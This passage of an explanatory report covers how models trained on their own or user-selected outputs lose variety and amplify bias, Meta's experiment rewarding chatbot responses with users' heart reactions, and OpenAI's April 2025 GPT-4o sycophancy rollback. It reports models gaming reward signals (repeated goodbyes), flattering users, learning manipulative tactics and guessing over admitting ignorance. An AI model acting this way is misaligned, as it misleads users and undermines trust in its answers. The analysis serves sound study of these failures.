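The effect on some professions was large. The model at first identified female nurses correctly about 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and by the end the gap had grown to 43 points. Women make up about 91% of the nurses in the test data, so male nurses are the kind of uncommon case that a model tends to lose. For attorneys, the gap in favor of men grew from 21 points to 49.

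Differences for individual professions also fluctuated widely. The difference for physicians fell from 44 points to 12 in a single round, and interior designers and rappers ended with smaller differences than they started with. The overall result is more convincing because the gap was above its starting value of 13.2 in all 20 synthetic rounds across the four set-ups.

A gap can shrink because the model is getting worse at the task for everyone, which is probably what happened in the few-shot version with continued training. The gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. By then, MMLU accuracy had dropped to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, and accuracy on the professions had fallen from 80% to 72%.

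Other bias tests gave mixed results. The score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the seeded version. But on CrowS-Pairs, the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype ended slightly lower, at 55.6% against 57.8%. The experiment also used only one small model, did no filtering, and discarded old data every round. It is good evidence that bias can grow unnoticed in a closed loop, but it is little help in estimating how fast that would happen in a leading model. Loops can also amplify harmless quirks, as OpenAI found when a fondness for goblins spread between its models.

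### Filtering and verification

Developers can try to keep synthetic text out of a corpus, or they can check it and keep only the good examples. Keeping it out requires recognising it, which Turgeman and Tirer describe as an unsolved problem. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a detector for unlabelled training data that checks whether rare content is missing, because earlier models are likely to have lost it. Records of where text came from would be more dependable, but most web text has none.

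Filtering for quality can make collapse worse if the filter removes good text because it is unusual. If a filter removes samples more than two standard deviations from the mean in every round of the bell-curve example, it discards fewer than 5% of them each time but cuts the variance to about 77% of its previous value. After ten rounds, less than 8% of the original variance remains, compared with about 90% when each round uses 100 unfiltered samples. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) also cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse.

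Verification is more promising when it uses information that the generating model lacks. A test suite can reject a faulty program regardless of the model's confidence, and a person can consult a source. A model that checks only whether text is plausible may pass on its own mistakes. The Skywork-Reward-V2 results fit this pattern, since filtering by people improved the reward model far more than filtering by language models alone. But that project did not test repeated training, so its results are not evidence that verification prevents collapse over many generations.

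Checking examples one at a time also misses harm caused by their proportions. Each synthetic biography of a female nurse could be realistic and accurate even if the set contained no male nurses. A developer would need to compare the whole synthetic set with reference data, for example by counting how often men appear in each profession, and then restore what is missing. Selection by users does not guard against this, because people choose the answer they like without seeing the rest of the dataset.

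## Training on the outputs that users choose

A model that trains on its own output can lose variety by chance alone. When users choose which outputs go into the next training set, their tastes also narrow the model's output, usually much faster. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens. It starts from the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request and lets the user enlarge one. The enlarged pictures are in a public dataset, JourneyDB, and a model that trains on it learns to imitate them. Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, even though the training data leaves out the rejected pictures.

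### How users' picks change the next model

In each round, the model produces K outputs independently and a user picks one. The Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two options to K, gives the chance that an output wins: e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all K outputs. The next model then trains to imitate the picks. If it learns them perfectly, the frequency of output *x* changes from *p*ₜ to

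$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_i)-r(x)}}\right]$$

where the *x*ᵢ are rival outputs from the same model. The expectation is K times the chance that *x* beats K − 1 random rivals. An output that wins one time in K keeps its frequency, while better ones gain and worse ones lose. No output can multiply its frequency by more than K in a single round, so the model changes more slowly when users see fewer options.

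Suppose a model has only two ways of writing the email to the landlord, a polite version A with a reward of 1 and a curt version B with a reward of 0. It writes each half the time, and users see two emails (K = 2). A quarter of the pairs contain two As, a quarter contain two Bs, and half contain one of each, from which users pick A 73% of the time. A therefore makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 62%, of the picks, and the next model writes it 62% of the time. If *a* is A's share, the rule for every round is

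$$a_{t+1}=a_t+0.46\,a_t(1-a_t)$$

The table shows A's share over ten rounds when the model trains only on users' picks and when half of each round's data is a fixed reference set with equal numbers of A and B.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' picks only | 50% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 99.7% |
| Half picks, half reference data | 50% | 56% | 59% | 60% | 61% |

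### Why average reward rises and variety disappears

In this example, the average reward equals *a*, and the variance of the reward is *a*(1 − *a*). The average therefore rises in each round by 0.46 times the variance. At the start, half of all pairs give users a choice between a polite email and an impolite one. By round 10, nearly every pair contains two polite emails, so the users' picks have little effect.

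Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any set of outputs, using the average of e raised to the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here *r*\* is the highest reward among the outputs of the first model. The average cannot exceed e raised to *r*\*, so the increases must shrink to zero, and the inequality allows this only if the variance also shrinks to zero. In the end the model produces only outputs with the top reward. If several outputs tie for the top, they keep their original proportions. The loop also cannot add new outputs, because an output that the first model never produces has a frequency of zero, and multiplication keeps it at zero.

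The resemblance to reinforcement learning is clearest when users choose from a very large number of outputs. Each round then multiplies an output's frequency by e raised to its reward and rescales the total to 100%. After *t* rounds,

$$p_t(x)\ \propto\ p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The reinforcement learning objective, which charges a price β for moving away from a frozen copy of the model, has the solution

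$$\pi(x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Training on picks for *t* rounds is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the first model as the frozen copy and β = 1/*t*, so one round corresponds to β = 1 and ten rounds to β = 0.1. A developer who runs reinforcement learning chooses β deliberately, but in the loop the anchor to the first model weakens whenever someone trains another model on the latest picks, even if nobody intended to optimise anything. The effect is weaker with two options per choice. A reaches 82% after three rounds, compared with 95% when the number of options is very large.

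### How reference data stops the collapse

If a share α of each round's data comes from a fixed reference set, the new frequency is a weighted average:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\alpha\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

where *H*ₜ(*x*) is the expectation from the first formula. In the email example with α = 0.5, A stops at about 61%. At that point the users' picks are 72% A, the reference set is 50% A, and the average of the two is 61% again. With only 10% reference data, A would settle at about 89%.

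Reference data restores what a model loses by accident in repeated training, but when users select the outputs, it also works against their preferences. When half the training data is reference data, the average reward is 0.61, whereas training only on the chosen outputs would have raised it almost to 1. The mathematics doesn't determine how much of that reward to give up for variety, so the developer has to decide.

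Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e raised to the reward stays above its level in the reference data. They also prove a limit on how far the model can move from that data if the reference share is greater than 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of outputs users see. This threshold is one-half for two outputs and three-quarters for four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the loop always settles on a single outcome above the same threshold. The threshold is not necessary, because with two emails and fixed tastes, any amount of reference data produces a single outcome.

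Zhao and colleagues also found that without reference data, the result is very sensitive to small changes in reward. If A and B had equal rewards, each would keep its 50% share. If B's reward were higher by 0.01, B would take over completely over hundreds of rounds. If half the data were reference data, the same difference would raise B's share to only about 50.1%.

### Tests on small images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory first on artificial patterns of points and then on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round of the image experiment, the model generated 50,000 images and the selection procedure kept 2,500. An image classifier supplied the rewards and a formula made the choices, with no people involved.

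When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds, as the theory predicts. A second test, more informative about bias, rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, so no class was favoured by name. The classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When real images made up two-thirds of the data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward rose for a while before levelling off.

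Precision, a measure of how realistic individual images look, rose in all three tests. As with the biographies of nurses, checking examples one at a time would miss the loss of whole classes.

These experiments were small, with 20 rounds taking about 22 hours on a single high-end chip. They support the theory for simple image models with simulated choosers. The effect on a chatbot is harder to predict, partly because a chatbot answers many different prompts. The loop might leave its answers varied across subjects but make all its letters to landlords read the same way.

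### Dishonest choosers

Some people might deliberately choose bad outputs, for example to harm a competitor's model. Wei and Zhang (2025) found in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that the loop still serves honest users if the dishonest choices correlate positively with honest users' tastes. If the correlation is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and the average reward may fluctuate or fall. In experiments on artificial and real datasets, a limited number of misleading choices pulled models away from their users' tastes.

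The benefit can remain even without the guarantee. Suppose 10% of the people choosing between the two emails are dishonest and prefer B as strongly as the others prefer A. A's growth slows by a fifth, but A still wins. B wins only if most of the choosers are dishonest.

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. In the email example, making half the training data reference data would keep A's share from falling below 39% even if every chooser were dishonest, but the model would then still write the worse email most of the time. The developer would also need some way to recognise unreliable choices.

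### Models that train on each other's outputs

Developers also train on text from other companies' models, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. One company's users can then influence another company's model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's. It finds that giving one model more user-selected data can make that model serve its own users worse.

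A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose extra picks directly raise a model's politeness by 1 point and lower its accuracy by 1 point, and its users care only about politeness. The second model learns from the less accurate text and passes half of the loss back, then half of that, and so on, for a total accuracy loss of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 points. If each lost point of accuracy also makes the model 0.8 points less polite, the indirect loss of politeness outweighs the direct gain, and the net change is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Zhang and colleagues' own numerical example, with a text model and an image model, is less convincing because its feedback is so strong that repeated training would move the models away from the stable point instead of towards it.

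Their main experiment used two CIFAR-10 image models with opposite colour preferences, one for warm and the other for cool. Each round's data was half real images and half selected ones. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected images per round, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%. The extra images improved its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in one setting with a larger share.

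The result is less surprising given that some of the extra images came from a model whose users wanted the opposite. The extra images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, which may account for part of the change. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe their experiments as "stress tests and existence proofs". The experiments show that more selection does not always help, but they do not measure how often it would do harm among commercial models.

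In a second experiment, one small language model summarised long articles, another paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on the other's outputs. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but each got better at handling the other's kind of text. A developer who tested each model only on its own task would have seen little sign that the models were influencing each other.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to larger networks of models without user choice. In these networks, training on each other's outputs makes the models more alike.

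### Users whose tastes follow the model

The work described so far assumes that users' tastes stay the same however long they use the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They cite evidence that people's opinions shift after they write with a biased AI assistant. In their theory, each output has features such as tone or subject, and its reward depends on how well those features match users' current taste. After each round of training, that taste moves part of the way towards the new model's average output.

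An early lead can then decide the outcome. Suppose users start with no preference between the two emails, and the model happens to write A 55% of the time. Users see more of A and come to prefer it slightly, so they pick it more often, and the next model writes it more often, until A eventually takes over. If B had started at 55%, B would have taken over instead, although neither email was better. Users would be satisfied either way, so a satisfaction survey could not reveal the problem.

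Wei and colleagues prove that this lock-in occurs for any output with a large enough initial advantage, but their proof requires a very large one. If the outputs have no features in common, the favourite must already make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users' taste must already be close to it. The email example suggests that a much smaller advantage can be enough, at least with two outputs.

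Reference data can remove the dependence on the starting point. Let η be the share of users' picks in each round's data, and let τ measure how strongly differences in reward affect choices. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and its users always reach the same single outcome if

$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1$$

where

$$L_p=2e^{2\tau}\left(2+e^{2\tau}\right),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The first constant limits how much a change in the current model can affect the next one, and the second limits the effect of a change in taste.

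This condition is extremely conservative. With τ = 1, as in the email example, it requires more than 99.7% reference data, but a direct calculation for the two emails shows that just over 20% is enough to bring both back to 50%, whichever led at the start. With 10%, the early leader would settle at about 87%. Drifting tastes therefore increase the need for reference data, since any amount led to a single outcome when tastes were fixed, but the general formula doesn't show how much a developer needs.

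The main experiments again used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 selected images per round for 20 rounds. When simulated users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95%, and when they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate. When 90% of the images in each round were real, the classes stayed close to equal with either initial preference. With τ = 5, as in these runs, the formula limits user-selected images to about one in ten billion, so the proof falls far short of covering the stable result.

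The experiment is also a weak test of drifting tastes. Taste moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so more than 80% of the original taste remained after 20 rounds. Users who wanted airplanes got them, much as they did when tastes were fixed. Further runs with different rates of drift also ended in lock-in, which again suggests that the initial taste largely determined the outcome. A better test would start with users who had no preference and a model that produced slightly more of one class.

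A developer who knows which classes are likely to disappear from a model's output can protect them with much less reference data by including more examples of those classes. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, and assigned higher costs to images of these classes. When an evenly balanced reference set made up half of the data, all four fell short. Raising its share to 80% met the target, at a cost of 65,600 units per round. A reference set with more images of the four classes met the target with a share of only 33%, at a cost of about 44,000 units.

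### When users want different things

In the original theory, every user has the same reward function. Zhao and colleagues let individual choices vary but treat the differences as noise around a shared reward, and the convergence results still hold. This model doesn't cover groups of users with opposite tastes.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop in which a model is trained on its own selected outputs, and each selection is made using the reward function of one of two groups, chosen at random. They prove that if the groups' preferences differ enough, the model can keep producing both kinds of output indefinitely, even without reference data. When the preferences are very far apart, the share of outputs that suit each group approaches that group's share of the selections.

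The proof assumes that users choose from a very large number of outputs. Minorities have the least protection when users see only two, as when a chatbot shows two answers side by side. Suppose half of the users prefer email A by 1 point and half prefer B by 1 point. If they see pairs, their choices cancel out and the two emails' shares stay where they started. If one group is even slightly larger, its favourite eventually takes over completely. More options help the minority because its members are more likely to find at least one output they like. With four options, the minority's email survives if the group makes more than about 38% of the choices. With a very large number of options, the threshold falls to 27%.

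Falahati and colleagues also tested their theory on CIFAR-10, with each simulated group preferring a different class. They measured variety as entropy, shown in the table as the equivalent number of equally common classes.

| Groups choosing the images | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|
| One group | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 80% and 20% | 1.1 |
| Two groups, 70% and 30% | 1.0 |
| Two groups, 60% and 40% | 2.2 |
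| Two groups, 50% and 50% | 3.0 |
| Five equal groups | 5.4 |

A group that made 30% of the choices had almost no lasting effect on variety. Disagreement among users therefore prevents collapse only when the groups are fairly balanced. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the choices of two groups that wanted texts of different lengths. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the model's text lengths remained.

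The developer usually selects outputs as well. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) examines a loop in which the developer filters the outputs first and the public then chooses among them. If the developer and the public share some favourites, only those remain. This is stricter than the case with two groups of users, where an output needed to please only one group.

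*The Alignment Game* concludes that if the developer and the public have no favourite outputs in common, the developer's favourites win and the public can only choose among them. That conclusion depends on how the training loop combines the two selections. If each selection multiplied an output's frequency by e raised to the selector's reward for that output, the order of the selections would not matter, and the output with the highest combined reward would win.

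### Imperfect training and misleading choices

Most of these proofs also assume that each new model reproduces the picks exactly, which requires unlimited capacity and data. A real model loses some rare outputs by chance, so variety may fall faster than the formulas predict. But it also generalises from its examples, so it may produce outputs that nobody picked, including some better than anything the first model could write, and these could slow the collapse. The theory is therefore a poor guide to exactly where a language model would end up. The predicted direction of change is more reliable, since the real neural networks in the image experiments had limited data and still moved towards whatever the choosers preferred.

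The word "reward" can also mislead, because in this theory it describes only what people choose. Suppose email A cites a legal deadline that does not exist and email B is accurate. If users pick A 73% of the time because it looks more authoritative, the mathematics is the same as before, and the share of emails with the false deadline rises from 50% to 82% in three rounds. The measured reward goes up while the emails get worse. If half the training data came from a reference set, that would keep the share from rising above 61%, but only if no more than half the emails in the set contained the false deadline. If the reference emails had all been checked for accuracy, the false deadline would eventually disappear.

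That last result follows from the same formula. When A is rare, users' choices multiply its share by at most 1.46. Mixing in an equal amount of data without A then halves that share, so it shrinks by more than a quarter each round. Reference data can therefore correct users' mistakes as well as preserve variety, if someone has checked it. The simulated choosers in these experiments had no real task to complete and could not be misled in this way, unlike the people whose heart reactions Meta used to train a chatbot.

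## Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a message to react with an emoji. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta turned one of these reactions, the heart, into a reward for training the model, then tested the results on live users.

### Why the team chose hearts

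The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret, and linked to whether people kept using the chatbot. It compared each person's first-day hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down with retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days later. The analysis controlled for several other factors, such as how many prompts the person sent that first day.

Hearts had the strongest positive link with staying. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52%. For the same difference in the share of thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower.

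Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. People also often sent one as they were leaving.

### From hearts to a score

The team trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a response would get a heart. The training data had one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. A random sample of that size would have contained about 1,000 hearts, so a model could have been 99.9% accurate by always predicting "no heart". The team therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%.

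This inflates the predicted probabilities. If the model predicts a 50% chance that a response gets a heart, the true chance at the normal rate is about 0.9%. The order of the responses stays the same, however, and training depends mainly on that order.

A response without a heart counts as a negative example, even though most such responses were probably fine. The data also contains no pairs of answers to the same request with one marked as better. Han and colleagues checked whether this matters by splitting up the pairs in an Anthropic dataset and keeping one answer from each. A reward model trained on the single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers. That is encouraging, but an annotator had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas most Meta users never reacted.

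When given two random responses from new conversations, one with a heart and one without, the heart model had an 85% chance of scoring the one with a heart higher. Some of that ability may be useless for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, found that models of user reactions can rely on recognising the type of conversation, since romantic role-play, for instance, gets a different mix of reactions than image requests do. This helps to predict hearts across all conversations, but not to choose between two answers to the same message.

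The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Training on the best of four responses

The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Suppose a user asks it for an email to a landlord. During training, the model writes four versions, the heart model scores them, and an update makes the highest-scoring one more likely. If one version ends with "You've got this! Wishing you all the best!", it will probably score highest. The user never sees the four emails. The model learns from synthetic text selected on the basis of other people's reactions to older answers.

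This is close to the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, except that the heart model replaces the user. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model partly serves the same purpose as the reference data in their theory.

Two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from annotators and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every run. The team varied only the weight on hearts, which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Adding hearts brought the total weight above 1, so hearts made up about 9% of the total in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

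Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how strongly each task influenced the shared model. They did not balance warmth against usefulness within a single email, and an answer written for the heart task apparently earned no reward for being useful.

### What happened with live users

The team randomly assigned each user to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table shows the change in heart reactions in this live test alongside the team's other measurements.

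| Version | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

In a million prompts, an increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 37%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's interval runs from less than 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can send many hearts.

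Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. A difference of 0.25 implies that a judge would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. By this measure, the losses were noticeable but not drastic.

Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, while refusals of harmless requests became slightly less common. The models seem to have become a little more willing to comply with requests of all kinds. But tripling the weight on hearts did not make the violations worse.

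The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Han and colleagues broke down the results by what people used the chatbot for. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, mostly the same areas where hearts had been common in the training data.

### Why the model kept saying goodbye

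Training on hearts also taught the model to end conversations. In one example, the moderate version answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said "Bye!" each time.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often sent hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The reward model learned the association but not the reason for it. Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version, but even the moderate version used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Responses from both versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

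The goodbyes probably received few hearts. If the percentages in the table apply to the live test, the aggressive version used "bye" about 21,000 more times and received 280 more hearts per million messages. Even if messages with goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 20 of the 280. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also gets a high helpfulness score. This would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage one in reply to "hello". They did not test this idea. Instead, they limited the problem by trying several weights and choosing a lower one.

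### Whose preferences do the hearts represent?

A rate of 0.1% could mean that every user sends a heart for one message in a thousand, or that 5% of users send one for every fiftieth message and the rest never do. In the second case, the reward model would learn what those 5% like and apply it to everyone.

*Reading Between the Lines* also found few ratings for its coding assistant, in about 2% of conversations. It found negative sentiment in developers' messages in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Users cannot complain with a heart, so a training set built on hearts does not distinguish an infuriating answer from an adequate one.

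Selection can badly distort even a simple average. If *q* is the share of answers that satisfy users, and *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user leave a rating, then

$$\text{share of positive ratings}=\frac{q\,s_+}{q\,s_+ + (1-q)\,s_-}$$

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) estimates that 83% of a deployed system's answers were satisfactory, although the raw ratings suggested only 34%. A gap this large would arise if dissatisfied users were 9.5 times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating.

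In simulations, the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points with a method that grouped conversations by topic, weighted each topic by its share of all traffic, and used rough knowledge of how often people send each kind of rating. Without that knowledge, the statistical models tested were still 22 to 33 points off.

Meta could use a similar method to stop companionship chats from dominating its training data. But because the method estimates average satisfaction, it cannot show which of two emails would please someone who never sends hearts.

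A small group of users can also have an outsized influence. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that models trained on simulated users' feedback learned manipulative tactics even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to them. Meta found nothing so serious in its experiment, but a search for changes in tone and repeated phrases could easily miss behaviour that appears in 2% of conversations.

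### Why refusals lose

People seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request, so the heart model gave some justified refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to remove unsafe examples from its training data with a simple classifier, but this helped only slightly. One likely reason is that removing harmful answers that got hearts does not add hearts to the refusals. The team kept the unfiltered data and relied on the separate safety reward, which limited the increase in violations to between one and two percentage points.

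The same problem affects a model that declines to answer because it does not know. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate 18 responses each. The responses included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones.

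Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it, but only when refusals were infrequent. Participants also did not think that a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer. Training on such reactions would give a model no reward for admitting ignorance and more reward for guessing.

The participants had no personal stake in the questions, which came from a standard test set. Someone who needed to know whether two medicines are safe together might well prefer a refusal to a wrong answer. But their reaction would reflect that preference only if they recognised that the answer was wrong.

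### Hearts, retention and benefit

The link with retention is weak evidence that hearts improve anything. People who already enjoy talking to a chatbot are likely both to send hearts and to come back, and controlling for first-day use only partly corrects for this. The A/B test could have separated cause from correlation, but Han and colleagues report its effect on hearts but not on retention.

The increase in hearts during the experiment also corresponds to only a tiny difference in retention. The aggressive version raised the share of messages that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the retention analysis measured hearts as a share of messages, that increase would be associated with a rise of about 0.02% in the odds of a user staying.

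Even a large effect on retention would not show that users were better off. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Compared with people whose chatbot criticised their behaviour, those whose chatbot took their side rated its responses 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

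The researchers had instructed the critical chatbot to treat the person's actions as unjustified, so the differences might have been smaller with a balanced one. Some participants may also have been justified in what they did. Still, the study shows that users can want to return to a chatbot even when the outcome for their relationships is worse.

*Who's in Charge?* found something similar in ratings of Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments and personal decisions to Claude, got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgments in ways that went against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Users can penalise harm they notice before they rate, but much of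 the harm from bad personal advice comes later. Meta's extra hearts were concentrated in the same kinds of personal conversation.

### The case for using hearts anyway

Han and colleagues treat hearts as a proxy for users' satisfaction and argue that annotators' preferences are a proxy too. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, but millions of users have goals the researchers did not anticipate. Hearts come from people using the product for their own purposes, and no one has to pay for the labels.

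The heart score also predicted hearts very well. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the team compared the average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in how often live users gave hearts, and the correlation was 0.95. Before releasing a new model, developers could therefore use the score to spot whether users will like it less.

None of those ten models had been trained on the score, so none had learned to exploit it. But the score held up reasonably well even for the two models that had been trained on it. It rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the confidence intervals for the live increase in hearts. However, a release check based on hearts alone would have approved the aggressive version despite its repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues recommend combining such a check with others for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety,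 and warn that by itself it would mainly reward a positive tone.

Meta's researchers regard the moderate version as a healthy balance. That view is defensible if a friendlier chatbot is worth a small loss of helpfulness and safety, but the evidence for the benefit is an uncertain increase of about 100 hearts per million prompts.

Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, were more cautious, although their social chatbots are meant to keep people engaged. They tested models that predict hearts, thumbs up and whether a user will continue the conversation, and judged them unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, which favoured flattery and farewells, and tended not to give one to clarifying questions. The team used annotators' preferences as the main reward, and the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation as extra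 scores for choosing which responses to train on. They did not use the heart predictions.

Seven of the eight versions that the team released this way increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. Developers can evidently make a chatbot more popular without rewarding it directly for users' reactions. But using annotator data did not remove the risk of reward hacking. The remaining version did not increase engagement, even though a reward model scored its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. OpenAI also had warning signs before its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which went wrong after the company added users' thumbs ratings to the rewards.

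## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and again in a longer account on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, added details that OpenAI had left out.

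### The update and the rollback

OpenAI builds each GPT-4o update by fine-tuning a base model and then running reinforcement learning with several rewards. Its teams test many small changes separately before combining them into one model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

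It is unclear how new this was. In its first post, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to shape its models' behaviour, as if this were routine. Ratings may therefore have influenced earlier versions in some other way.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and complaints began at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found more serious faults, such as the model fuelling users' anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

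### How added rewards can reverse a ranking

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user plans to spend their savings on a café. The model can write a candid reply that points out the risks or a flattering one that praises the idea. The primary reward is 0.8 for the candid reply and 0.6 for the flattering one. A thumbs reward is 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one, and a second new reward, which also favours agreeable answers, has the same values. The last column uses the formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, which writes each reply half the time, with β = 0.05.

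| Weights | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Share of candid replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 98% |
| Primary 80%, one new reward 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | 83% |
| Primary 60%, two new rewards 20% each | 0.68 | 0.72 | 31% |

With either new reward alone, the candid reply still scores higher, so a team that tested them separately could reasonably approve both. Together they put the flattering reply ahead, even though the primary reward's scores for the two replies haven't changed. The rise in flattering replies from 2% to 17% in the second row is a warning sign, but a test that checked only which reply the model usually gives would miss it.

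### What OpenAI did not measure

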